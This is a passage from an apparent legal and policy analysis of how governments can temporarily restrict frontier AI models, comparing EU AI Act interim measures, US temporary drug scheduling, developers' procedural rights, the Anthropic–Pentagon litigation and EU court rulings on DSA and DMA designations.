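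|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Risk of serious damage to users | Risk of serious and irreparable damage to users | Risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the AI Act covers |
| Evidence | Prima facie finding of an infringement | The same, for certain core duties | Prima facie finding of an infringement |
| Main case | Must be under way | Must be under way | Not yet open |
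| Duration | A specified period, renewable | A specified period, renewable | No limit given |

A prima facie finding means that a first examination of the evidence points to a violation. The Commission decides in all three cases, though under the DMA it must first consult a committee of member states.

The last two rows matter most. A platform under interim measures knows that the Commission has opened a case and that the order will expire unless renewed. A model developer has neither assurance. The Commission could keep a model off the market on a first impression, and the regulation's text would not require it ever to open the main case.

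The power might not survive in court. The Commission published a draft of the clause in March (PPC Land, *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, 2026). CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, objected that procedural rules can't create powers the Act lacks, and that the Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, meaning finished products, and not against the models inside them. It wanted the Commission to delete the clause, or at least to require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk and let developers respond. The Commission kept the clause without adding either safeguard.

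The industry group has an obvious interest here, but its legal point is serious. The regulation's preamble explains the other main provisions but never mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it withdraw a model, and that the clause only sets out how to use that power in urgent cases.

Even if the clause is valid, it is poorly suited to capability determinations, because it requires a probable violation, not just a dangerous model. To act against the hacking model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the Commission would most likely have to find that the developer had probably breached its duty to notify. That finding would indirectly amount to a provisional determination. If the developer had notified the Commission and met all its other duties, there would be no violation to find, however dangerous the model was.

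The dispute over whether the Act applies during testing also affects interim measures. Even if the Act does apply, an order keeping OpenAI's internal prototype off the market would have achieved nothing, since OpenAI never meant to sell it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), suggests a more useful measure, which is to restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

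Interim powers aren't always fast. In 2019 the Commission imposed its first interim measures in 18 years, on the chipmaker Broadcom under ordinary competition law, almost four months after opening the case. Threatening to use interim powers can work sooner. In April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to suspend a rewards program in TikTok Lite under the DSA, and TikTok suspended the program itself two days later.

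### How US law bans a drug temporarily

American drug law has a more complete model. The government normally needs a scientific evaluation from the health department and a public rulemaking before it can control a new drug. Makers of synthetic drugs can change a molecule before that process ends, so in 1984 Congress created temporary scheduling, now in section 811(h) of title 21 of the US Code. It lets the Attorney General, who delegates the job to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), temporarily put a substance in Schedule I, the strictest category, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety".

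To control a drug temporarily, the DEA has to consider only three of the usual eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale, and the risk to public health. It must publish its intention and grounds at least 30 days before issuing the order, notify the health department, and take account of the department's comments. The order expires after two years. The DEA can extend it by up to one year, but only if proceedings for permanent control are under way, and the temporary order ends when those proceedings do. Courts can't review the order directly, but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can challenge it when prosecuted.

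The rule on extensions is the part most worth copying. Requiring an agency to start the full review before it gets more time would close the largest gap in the EU's regulation. The duty to consult scientists could also be copied. In the US, for example, the Commerce Department could be required to get a written opinion from CAISI, its own testing center, before restricting a model.

The thirty-day notice period might suit a model awaiting release, since the government's voluntary early access lasts just as long, but it would be far too long for a model already helping attackers. Publishing the grounds could also teach people how to jailbreak the model. Officials could instead give the developer the evidence privately and allow a day or two for an answer. Some form of notice is worth keeping because it catches mistakes. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the active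 ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people use for pain, but it withdrew the plan in October after objections from the public and members of Congress.

Other features depend on the nature of drugs. A molecule stays the same, but a developer can change a model's safeguards within weeks, as Anthropic did, so an AI order should end once testers confirm the fix. A two-year order would also outlast most leading models. The DEA can cite drug seizures and overdoses as evidence, while officials judging a model may have only test results.

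The bar on court review would be the worst thing to copy. A drug order applies to everyone who makes or sells the substance, but an order against a model usually affects one company, so officials have more opportunity to punish a company they dislike. Rozenshtein notes that in June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and that the defense secretary, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. This doesn't prove favoritism, but a court would want to ask about it. EU law allows developers to go to court, though A&L Goodbody's *EU General Courts refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* describes how judges there have mostly refused to suspend designations of online platforms during a challenge.

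### Making a temporary order end

An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a restriction will be short. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned all substances chemically related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. Lawmakers had to vote each time, but an agency that could renew its own order might never have to defend it in public.

A law could limit an emergency order against an AI model to about two weeks, with one extension if the full review had begun and the early results supported the order. The Fable 5 dispute, which took 18 days, would have fitted within the extended limit. A second order should require new evidence; otherwise, officials could keep a model off the market with a series of short bans. With a time limit, a dangerous model could return automatically because evaluators ran out of time. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by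 letting the mildest effective restriction, such as a block on one kind of request, last longer than a complete shutdown.

Officials also need a standard for judging a report like Amazon's. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion alone would have raised doubts about the June order. Companies shouldn't make the final decision on when a government may stop them, but a regulator could adopt these criteria and set its own thresholds.

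An expiry date wouldn't undo the promises a company makes to get an order lifted. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company has promised the government expanded early access to its models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing. Anthropic describes these commitments as partly a continuation of earlier work, and some of them may be good policy. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. An 18-day order may thus have made a voluntary program less voluntary for every developer, without a vote in Congress and with no set end to the pressure.

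## What rights does a developer have against a designation?

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details of the government's concern. Without those details, a company can't tell whether officials have found a real danger or misread a test. Procedural rights exist mostly to catch such mistakes, and the EU and the US recognize roughly the same ones.

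| Right | What it means in a dispute about a model | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learning that a ruling is coming | Before the ruling, unless the matter is urgent | The same |
| Seeing the evidence | Checking which version officials tested, and how | Access to the company's own file, minus secrets | The unclassified evidence |
| Being heard | Pointing out errors | At least 10 working days to comment | Usually a written reply |
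| Reasons | Knowing which finding to contest | The exact grounds | An explanation that fits the evidence |
| An impartial decider | A ruling from someone with no stake in it | A right under the EU Charter | A constitutional right, though one agency may both investigate and decide |
| Trade secrets | Handing over training details without rivals seeing them | Officials must keep them confidential | Federal employees who leak them commit a crime |
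| Review by a court | A judge who can cancel the ruling | The General Court | A federal court, if the ruling has legal effects |

A developer's right to see the evidence can conflict with a competitor's right to confidentiality. The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones available, so its file might include a competitor's unpublished test scores, which the developer would want to see to check the comparison.

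### The EU's borrowed rules

Article 94 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which covers inspections of products such as toys and machinery. Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for a decision, send it to the company without delay, and explain how and by when the company can challenge it. Before deciding, the authority must give the company at least 10 working days to comment. If the matter is too urgent for that, it can act at once, but it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

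Article 94 may not cover designations. Article 18 applies to any "measure, decision or order", which seems broad enough to include them, but Article 94 is among the Act's enforcement provisions and designation is in a different chapter. The Commission would gain little by arguing that Article 94 doesn't apply, because Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, requires much the same. It entitles everyone to impartial and fair treatment by EU institutions within a reasonable time, including a hearing before any individual decision that would harm them, access to their file, and reasons for the decision. The Charter sets no minimum number of days for a reply, so a developer relying on it alone might get less time.

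The rules for the Commission's new power to order interim measures against a model do not provide for a hearing. Article 94 may also apply to these orders, in which case the developer would be entitled to a hearing, though possibly after the order is made.

A designated developer must wait six months to request a reassessment, but it has just over two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the designation. A developer that waits for the reassessment before suing will therefore miss the deadline to challenge the original designation. It could probably challenge a refusal to reassess if the Commission had considered new facts, but that is a narrower case.

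The General Court can annul a designation if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. It can't replace the Commission's decision with its own, so the Commission could correct the error and designate the model again. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The designation normally stays in force while the case is under way.

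A developer whose model enters the category through the compute threshold has no designation to challenge. It would have to submit a rebuttal and, if the Commission rejected it, challenge that rejection. The Commission has no deadline for replying, so the developer might wait a long time for a decision it could take to court.

### How American courts test a decision

In the US, a developer would rely mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and the constitutional right to due process. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from the Anthropic case described below, sets out the tests for both.

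The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court set aside an agency's decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A decision fails this test if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment. For example, a court might set aside a ruling that a model has crossed a hacking threshold if officials held the developer's politics against it or ignored proof that they had tested the wrong version. It probably wouldn't do so just because the judge would have chosen a different token budget for the test.

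A court can block a designation if the evidence for it is weak. On August 7, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec, a biotechnology firm, as a "Chinese military company" (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The judge concluded that all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient, so the designation was likely arbitrary.

Due process concerns how much chance a company gets to contest a decision. Courts apply a balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. The judge weighs the interest the company stands to lose against the government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure. The judge also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much another safeguard would help. This last factor would probably favor AI developers, because a developer that knows its model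 well can often spot a testing error within a day.

Due process protects only liberty and property, so a company must first show that the government deprived it of one or the other. Damage to its reputation isn't enough by itself. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the company must also have lost a legal right, such as the right to be considered for government contracts.

### An insurer and some wind farms

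*MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* is a good American comparison for a capability determination, because officials had to judge how much damage one company might do to everyone else. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress allowed a council of regulators to place large financial firms under stricter supervision. The council began a detailed review of the insurer MetLife in July 2013 and designated it for that supervision in December 2014.

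In March 2016 a federal judge struck down MetLife's designation. She found that the council had abandoned parts of its own published guidance without explaining why. For example, the guidance called for assessing how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress, but the council had assumed the distress. The council had also refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife, although the law required it to weigh any risk-related factors it considered appropriate. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in 2018.

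The first finding would easily apply to AI. An agency that publishes one testing protocol and then uses a different one without saying so would probably lose a challenge. A developer facing a classified threshold can't make that argument unless it knows what the protocol was.

The finding on costs is harder to apply. Other courts don't have to follow it, and the council added a cost-benefit test to its guidance in 2019 and removed it in 2023. There is also a good reason to keep costs out of a capability ruling, because whether a model can break into a network doesn't depend on what the resulting duties cost. Costs matter more when officials choose the threshold and the duties.

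*Ralls v. CFIUS* concerned secret evidence. In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near Navy training airspace. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) held that they could still review whether the process had been fair.

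The court held that Ralls had been denied due process because it never saw any of the evidence. The company was entitled to notice, to the unclassified evidence behind the decision and to a chance to rebut it, but not to the classified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015, and Ralls did not keep the wind farms.

The same court extended this reasoning on August 18, 2026, in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had also listed as a military company. Morgan Lewis (2026) reports that the Pentagon must provide the unclassified basis for a proposed designation. A lower court had excused the lack of notice because Hesai hadn't shown that a hearing would have changed anything, but the appeals court refused to presume that a hearing would have made no difference.

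Hesai nevertheless stayed on the list. The D.C. Circuit (2026) sent the designation back to the Pentagon without canceling it, as it often does when the only errors are procedural. It also noted that the Pentagon had already published a new list in June, which included Hesai again and this time gave reasons. A company that wins on procedure may therefore remain designated and get only a better explanation.

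### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best-known recent dispute involves an AI company, but it concerns how a model may be used rather than what it can do. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, prohibited the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

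In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems, under two laws, sections 3252 and 4713 of different titles of the US Code. The company received notice of the second designation on March 4, but Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that the determination itself didn't arrive until March 19.

Developers challenge designations under the two laws in different courts. A company excluded under section 4713 can petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed such a petition on March 9. The same day, according to A&O Shearman, it challenged its designation under the other law and the two February announcements in a federal court in California.

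Anthropic won in California on August 27, when Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and broken the Administrative Procedure Act. The government based its entire case on a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers stopped relying on the claim, but Anthropic had learned of it only by suing, so it had no earlier chance to correct the mistake.

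Judge Lin accepted that real urgency can excuse the government from giving notice first, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. She found no such urgency here, because the remaining worry was that Anthropic might sabotage a future model, and the Pentagon decides when to install new models.

The decision-maker's impartiality was also in doubt. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its top intelligence official, but this one came from Emil Michael, who was negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic. The day after the Pentagon finalized the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The judge held that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and its enforcement permanently barred, though the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

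In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend Anthropic's section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with interference in military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion.

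The rulings differ partly because the laws do. Section 3252 covers sabotage by an "adversary", and Judge Lin didn't think a stubborn contractor was one. Section 4713 covers manipulation by "any person" and lets an agency postpone notice and the company's reply for urgent national security reasons. But the judges also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon's fears, and a developer can't know in advance which view its judge will take.

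On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to grant the request. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would.

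These rulings tell us more about how courts review procedure than about how they would review a finding on capability. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the decisive error in the California case concerned a simple fact, namely who can access a model once it is installed. A judge would find it much harder to decide whether a hacking test had used too few tokens.

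### Could a developer challenge a covered frontier model ruling?

Suppose the NSA Director rules that a model has passed the classified hacking test and is a "covered frontier model", and the developer thinks the test was faulty. Before considering the test, a court would ask whether the developer has standing, meaning that the ruling caused it a concrete injury that a court could remedy. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the ruling must also be final and have legal consequences.

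Both requirements are hard to meet while the scheme is voluntary and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, does not include licensing. The label may not even hurt the developer's reputation, since some customers would take it as proof that the model is powerful.

The developer would have a stronger case if the label caused it concrete harm. If the label leaked and customers left, the developer could show a financial injury, though the government would reply that the customers' choices weren't a legal consequence of the label. If an agency refused to consider bids involving covered models until the NSA had reviewed them, the developer would have lost the right to compete for contracts, an injury courts readily recognize. The contract conditions that Tillipman expects would therefore make the program easier to challenge, as well as harsher.

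Informal pressure is harder to classify. Judge Lin treated Hegseth's social media announcement as a final decision, despite its lack of formal procedure, because Hegseth told contractors to comply immediately. A developer could make a similar argument if an official told it to hold back a model. But a developer that had agreed to wait would have to show that it had no real choice. It also might not want to sue an agency that will review its next model.

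Once in court, the developer's best argument is probably that no statute allows the government to attach consequences to the label. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that most regulations need a basis in an existing statute, and that agencies' definitions can be challenged in ways that Congress's cannot. It also notes that courts defer less than they once did to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The definition of a covered frontier model appears in neither a statute nor a published regulation.

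An argument that the ruling was arbitrary would be weaker. The order doesn't say what score is too high, so the government could claim that the law leaves the decision entirely to the agency. The APA exempts such decisions from review, though courts can generally still hear constitutional claims about them.

Secret evidence also makes a designation harder to challenge. *Ralls* entitles a company only to unclassified material, which might be almost nothing if the whole test is classified. Judges can read classified evidence without showing it to the company, but a judge reading alone is unlikely to notice that a tool failed halfway through a test. In *Al Haramain*, a 2012 case about an Islamic charity, a federal appeals court suggested an unclassified summary or access for a lawyer with a security clearance as partial remedies. For a model, the summary could include the version tested, whether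 its safeguards were on, the token budget and the general kind of attack. A developer could use that to find many errors without learning the test questions.

EU courts have been stricter about secret evidence. In the 2013 *Kadi* case, about a Saudi businessman on a terrorism sanctions list, the Court of Justice held that judges must decide on the material they have been shown, so an authority can't rely on evidence it withholds from the court. The Commission's criteria for designation are public, so this rule would matter mainly if a member state's intelligence service supplied the evidence about a model.

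### Is there time for all this?

One objection to giving developers full procedural rights is that the process would be too slow. The Financial Stability Oversight Council spent 17 months reviewing MetLife before designating it, and the court case took more than a year after that. A dangerous model could be in wide use in that time. Advance notice also gives a developer time to release the model, or publish its weights, before the ruling.

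However, the most useful rights take only days. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so allowing two weeks for a reply would have added little delay and could have exposed the memo's main error. Before a release, a reply might add no delay. If the NSA sent its preliminary findings on day 15 of its 30-day access period, the developer could have 10 days to answer and the agency would still have five to decide.

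When a delay of even a few days would be dangerous, officials can rule provisionally and hear the developer afterwards. The EU's Article 18 and section 4713 both allow this, so it needs no new legal theory.

A later hearing is weaker because officials have already committed themselves, perhaps publicly. Anthropic did get its section 4713 designation reconsidered. According to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it received the answer by June 4, three months after the designation, and the designation stayed in force. A law could require someone other than the original official to hear the developer's reply. It could also forbid any extension of a provisional ruling until that hearing has taken place, which would give officials a reason to hold it quickly.

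## What have EU courts said about comparable designations?

No court has ruled on an AI Act designation, and the Commission doesn't appear to have made one. The closest guidance comes from disputes over two older EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) does the same for "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers.

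The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes several thresholds. It needs either EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and it must offer the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years running.

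Like the AI Act, both laws rely on a numerical threshold, the company's own figures and Commission decisions. The DMA also lets a company try to rebut the presumption. These are the main cases so far, all from the General Court.

| Case | What the company disputed | Result | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, July 2024 | Whether TikTok's figures made it a gatekeeper | Lost | Before the Court of Justice |
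| Zalando, September 2025 | How the Commission counted its users | Lost | Company said it would appeal |
| Meta and TikTok, September 2025 | How the Commission calculated their supervisory fees | Won | None confirmed |
| Amazon, November 2025 | Whether the DSA's designation rule violates fundamental rights | Lost | Company said it would appeal |
| Meta, June 2026 | The designations of Messenger and Marketplace | Lost on Messenger, won on Marketplace | None confirmed |
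| Apple, July 2026 | The App Store, a duty attached to iOS, and iMessage | Lost | None confirmed |

### How strong must a rebuttal be?

TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, and its owner, ByteDance, accepted that it met the DMA's thresholds. But ByteDance argued that the figures were misleading, because most of its market value came from China and its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. It also pointed out that many TikTok users used rival services too. The Commission rejected these arguments without opening a market investigation, the DMA's procedure for examining a serious rebuttal.

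To get an investigation under the DMA, a company must present arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. In *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), the General Court of the European Union interpreted this as requiring "a high degree of plausibility", rejecting ByteDance's view that raising doubts should be enough. The company doesn't have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and it can use evidence that isn't numerical as long as the evidence relates directly to the thresholds.

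ByteDance didn't meet that standard. The judges accepted the Commission's view that a company with a high global value has the money to expand in Europe, wherever that value comes from.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, which heard the case on May 12, 2026. It was the first gatekeeper case to reach the EU's top court, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* reports that ByteDance accused the General Court of merging the test for getting an investigation with the harder test for escaping designation.

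On October 15, Advocate General Biondi, who advises the judges, proposed dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi would keep the General Court's standard and require arguments with "no easily identifiable weaknesses". But Biondi also thinks the Commission must open an investigation whenever a company meets that standard, even though under the DMA it only "may" do so. His opinion covers only part of the appeal, and the judges don't have to follow it. They don't appear to have ruled by early December.

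The outcome matters for AI because the Commission borrowed the word "manifestly" for its guidelines on general-purpose models. If judges read it the same way there, a developer whose model is just over the compute threshold would need good evidence that the model is much less capable than the leading ones to avoid designation. Showing that benchmarks are unreliable wouldn't be enough.

However, a company that meets the DMA's standard only triggers an investigation, after which the Commission can still designate it. The AI Act has no such stage, so a successful rebuttal would seem to take a model out of the category immediately. A court could therefore accept a strict standard. It could also find that the Commission had no right to borrow the word from another law.

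According to Schrepel, Biondi would require a company to submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. An online platform already has its users by then, but an AI developer may have only forecasts to submit. The rule would therefore be much harsher for AI developers, unless the Commission let them add test results later.

### The rebuttals that worked

Some companies have persuaded the Commission not to designate services that met the DMA's thresholds. The Commission found Apple's arguments about iMessage strong enough to open an investigation in September 2023, and closed it five months later without designating the service. It also investigated Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and designated none of them. It accepted similar arguments about Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser without an investigation.

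Being small relative to rivals seems to have helped most. Bing had more than 45 million users but was tiny beside Google Search, and Edge was much smaller than Google's Chrome. For iMessage, it also mattered that few businesses used it to reach customers. Under the DMA's preamble, the Commission should consider how far a service exceeds the thresholds and how important it is among services of its kind. TikTok's lawyers also argued that it was small beside its rivals, but by then it had about half as many EU users as Facebook.

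The preamble tells the Commission to disregard claims that a company's conduct makes markets more efficient. The AI guidelines similarly disregard a developer's safeguards. In both cases, officials first decide whether the company is powerful enough to need the duties, then consider its behavior.

An AI developer's closest equivalent to the Bing argument is that its model used a lot of compute but is far behind the best models. That argument is less secure than Microsoft's. Anyone can measure a search engine's share of searches, which rarely changes much in a month, whereas a model's distance from the leaders depends on which tests the developer chose, and a better scaffold could close much of the gap.

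A company that persuades the Commission not to designate its product may still have to defend that decision in court. Opera, which makes a competing browser, has challenged the decision not to designate Edge. A rival AI developer might bring a similar challenge if the Commission accepted a weak rebuttal. A campaign group would find it much harder to bring one, because EU courts generally require outsiders to show that a decision affects them directly and individually.

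### Who loses when the data are mixed together?

Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando argued that the Commission should have counted only people who had seen other sellers' products, but it couldn't identify them. The General Court therefore let the Commission count all 83 million visitors, according to Digital Watch's *CJEU confirms Zalando’s status as very large online platform under DSA*.

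After the ruling, Zalando complained to Euronews (2025) that the law has no common method for counting users, so the Commission applies it unevenly. The judges had already rejected Zalando's argument that the rules were too uncertain. They found that a company unable to separate its own data can't expect the Commission to assume the lower user count.

A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an AI model that refuses to do part of a test. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses the other 30. If the developer can't show how many of the refused tasks the model could do, the regulator could count all 30 as successes, as OpenAI already does. That seems fair, because the developer could have found out by testing a version without safeguards.

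The reasoning works less well for other gaps in the evidence. Zalando couldn't have had more users than visitors, so the Commission's figure was a maximum. If a developer tests a model with too few tokens, nobody knows how much higher the score might have been. A regulator could require another test, but it couldn't assume the worst, because that would mean assuming the model can do everything.

Companies have also disputed which services the Commission should count together. Apple runs five App Stores, for iPhones, iPads, watches, Mac computers and televisions, and argued that only the iPhone store passed the thresholds. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) treats all five as one service, because developers use each to sell apps and customers use each to get them. Apple pointed to differences in how often people use each store and what kinds of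 apps they download, but the judges didn't accept that these differences gave the stores different purposes.

AI developers often sell several versions of a model, such as a fast one, one that reasons at length and one with extra tools. A developer might argue that each is a separate model and that only one has crossed the threshold. The Apple ruling gives the Commission some help against this argument, but purpose isn't the right test for capability. Two versions can both be built to write software when only one can break into a network. The judges also accepted that Apple's operating systems could be separate services because each controls a particular kind of device, so the right grouping depends on what the law is meant to measure.

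### A method in the wrong legal form

On September 10, 2025, a week after Zalando lost its case, Meta and TikTok won their challenges to the supervision fees that the Commission charges large platforms. Each fee depends partly on the platform's number of users, so the Commission needed a common way to estimate that number. It set out its method in the decisions it sent to the companies.

The General Court held that the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act. The method for counting users was an essential part of calculating the fees, so the DSA required the Commission to set it out in a delegated act. A delegated act is a general rule that the Commission writes under powers from the legislature, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The Commission had instead used implementing decisions, which apply existing rules to particular companies. The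 court annulled the fee decisions but kept them in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the mistake. It didn't find that the Commission had miscounted any company's users.

The Commission could make the same mistake with a method for measuring capability. Suppose it first announces, in a decision designating one model, that every hacking test must allow 100 million tokens per task and count refusals as successes. The developer could argue that this is a general rule and that the Commission should have adopted it by delegated act. The AI Act provides for delegated acts to change the compute threshold and to add benchmarks and indicators.

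That argument would be weaker than Meta's and TikTok's. The DSA specifically required the Commission to set the fee method in a delegated act, whereas the AI Act lets it weigh a list of criteria for each model. Officials could probably choose a token budget for testing one model and explain why it suited that model. Using the same budget and passing score for every model would look more like setting a rule.

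A developer might also be able to challenge the guidelines on counting training compute, because the counting method could determine whether a model close to 10^25 operations crosses the threshold. The developer could ask a court to apply the Act's wording instead.

In Zalando, the judges let the Commission designate a platform without a common method for counting users, but in the fee rulings they stopped it from using a common method that it had adopted in the wrong form. Cautious officials might conclude that publishing no method is safer. Developers would then find it harder to predict designations, and one model could be designated while another with the same abilities was not.

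### Old evidence about a changed product

Meta's Marketplace, where Facebook users buy and sell goods, is the clearest example of the Commission losing a designation case. On July 31, 2023, Meta limited how many items each user could list, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. Five weeks later, the Commission designated Marketplace, relying on data from the previous three years.

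The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on the ruling, says the Commission had to judge Marketplace as it was on the day of the decision. The Commission had mentioned Meta's changes but hadn't properly analyzed their effect, and the judges called some of the reasoning "hypothetical and incomplete". Meta couldn't tell from the decision why Marketplace still qualified for designation, and the court couldn't check whether the Commission was right.

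The judges didn't find that the new limit took Marketplace outside the law. A better analysis might have supported the same designation, so a company can't be sure of avoiding designation by changing its product at the last minute. But officials have to address the change, even if they suspect the company made it to avoid designation.

AI models change more often than online marketplaces. If the Commission tested a model in April and designated it in September, the developer might have released a stronger or weaker checkpoint in between. The Commission would then need to explain why the April results still applied, which might be easiest if it reran a few tests. The ruling could also apply quite directly to the AI Act's presumption about models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the same number as in the DMA. A developer that changed how it registers customers could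 start a similar dispute.

The Commission had already removed Marketplace from its list in April 2025, after further changes took the service below 10,000 business users. The case continued because removing a designation ends its effects only from that day on, as the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2026) explains. Meta had been required to follow the DMA's rules for Marketplace since March 2024. For the same reason, an AI developer could probably continue a case about a model it no longer sells, though winning might do little for its business. The Commission called the effect of its defeat "limited", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026).

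Meta lost its challenge to Messenger's designation, in which it had described Messenger as merely Facebook's chat function. The court noted that Messenger has its own apps and that people can use it without Facebook. It also allowed the Commission to count people who use both services. Meta had about a week to respond to the Commission's preliminary view, less than the 10 working days the AI Act usually allows, but the court found that the Commission had respected Meta's rights of defense.

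### Attacking the law instead of the number

In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon argued before the General Court of the European Union that the DSA's designation rule violates fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and equal treatment. It said online shops don't pose the same risks to society as social networks. Amazon didn't dispute its user count, and the judgment records that it had itself published a figure above 45 million.

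The General Court accepted that the duties restrict Amazon's freedom to run its business and can be expensive. But it found the restriction justified, because a shop with that many users can expose a large part of the population to illegal products. Lawmakers have wide discretion in choosing a threshold, so the judges asked only whether the lawmakers had made an obvious error.

A developer that called the 10^25 threshold arbitrary would probably get a similar answer. It would do better to argue that the threshold is outdated. The AI Act requires the Commission to update it when necessary, so a court might take a long failure to do so more seriously than a complaint about the original choice.

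Apple's challenge to one of the gatekeeper duties failed for a different reason. The DMA requires Apple to make iOS work with other companies' products, and Apple tried to contest that duty in its case against the designation that triggered it. The judges refused to consider the argument because the designation was based on a different article of the law and Apple could challenge the duty later, for example if the Commission ordered it to take specific steps. A developer could likewise struggle to challenge the AI Act's testing duties in a case about whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk category.

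Apple also objected to the Commission classifying iMessage as a particular kind of messaging service without designating it. The court wouldn't hear that complaint either, because the classification alone created no duties. A court would probably also refuse to hear a developer's challenge to a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The developer would have to wait for the Commission to act on the alert, and customers might have heard about the alert by then.

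### Waiting for the judges

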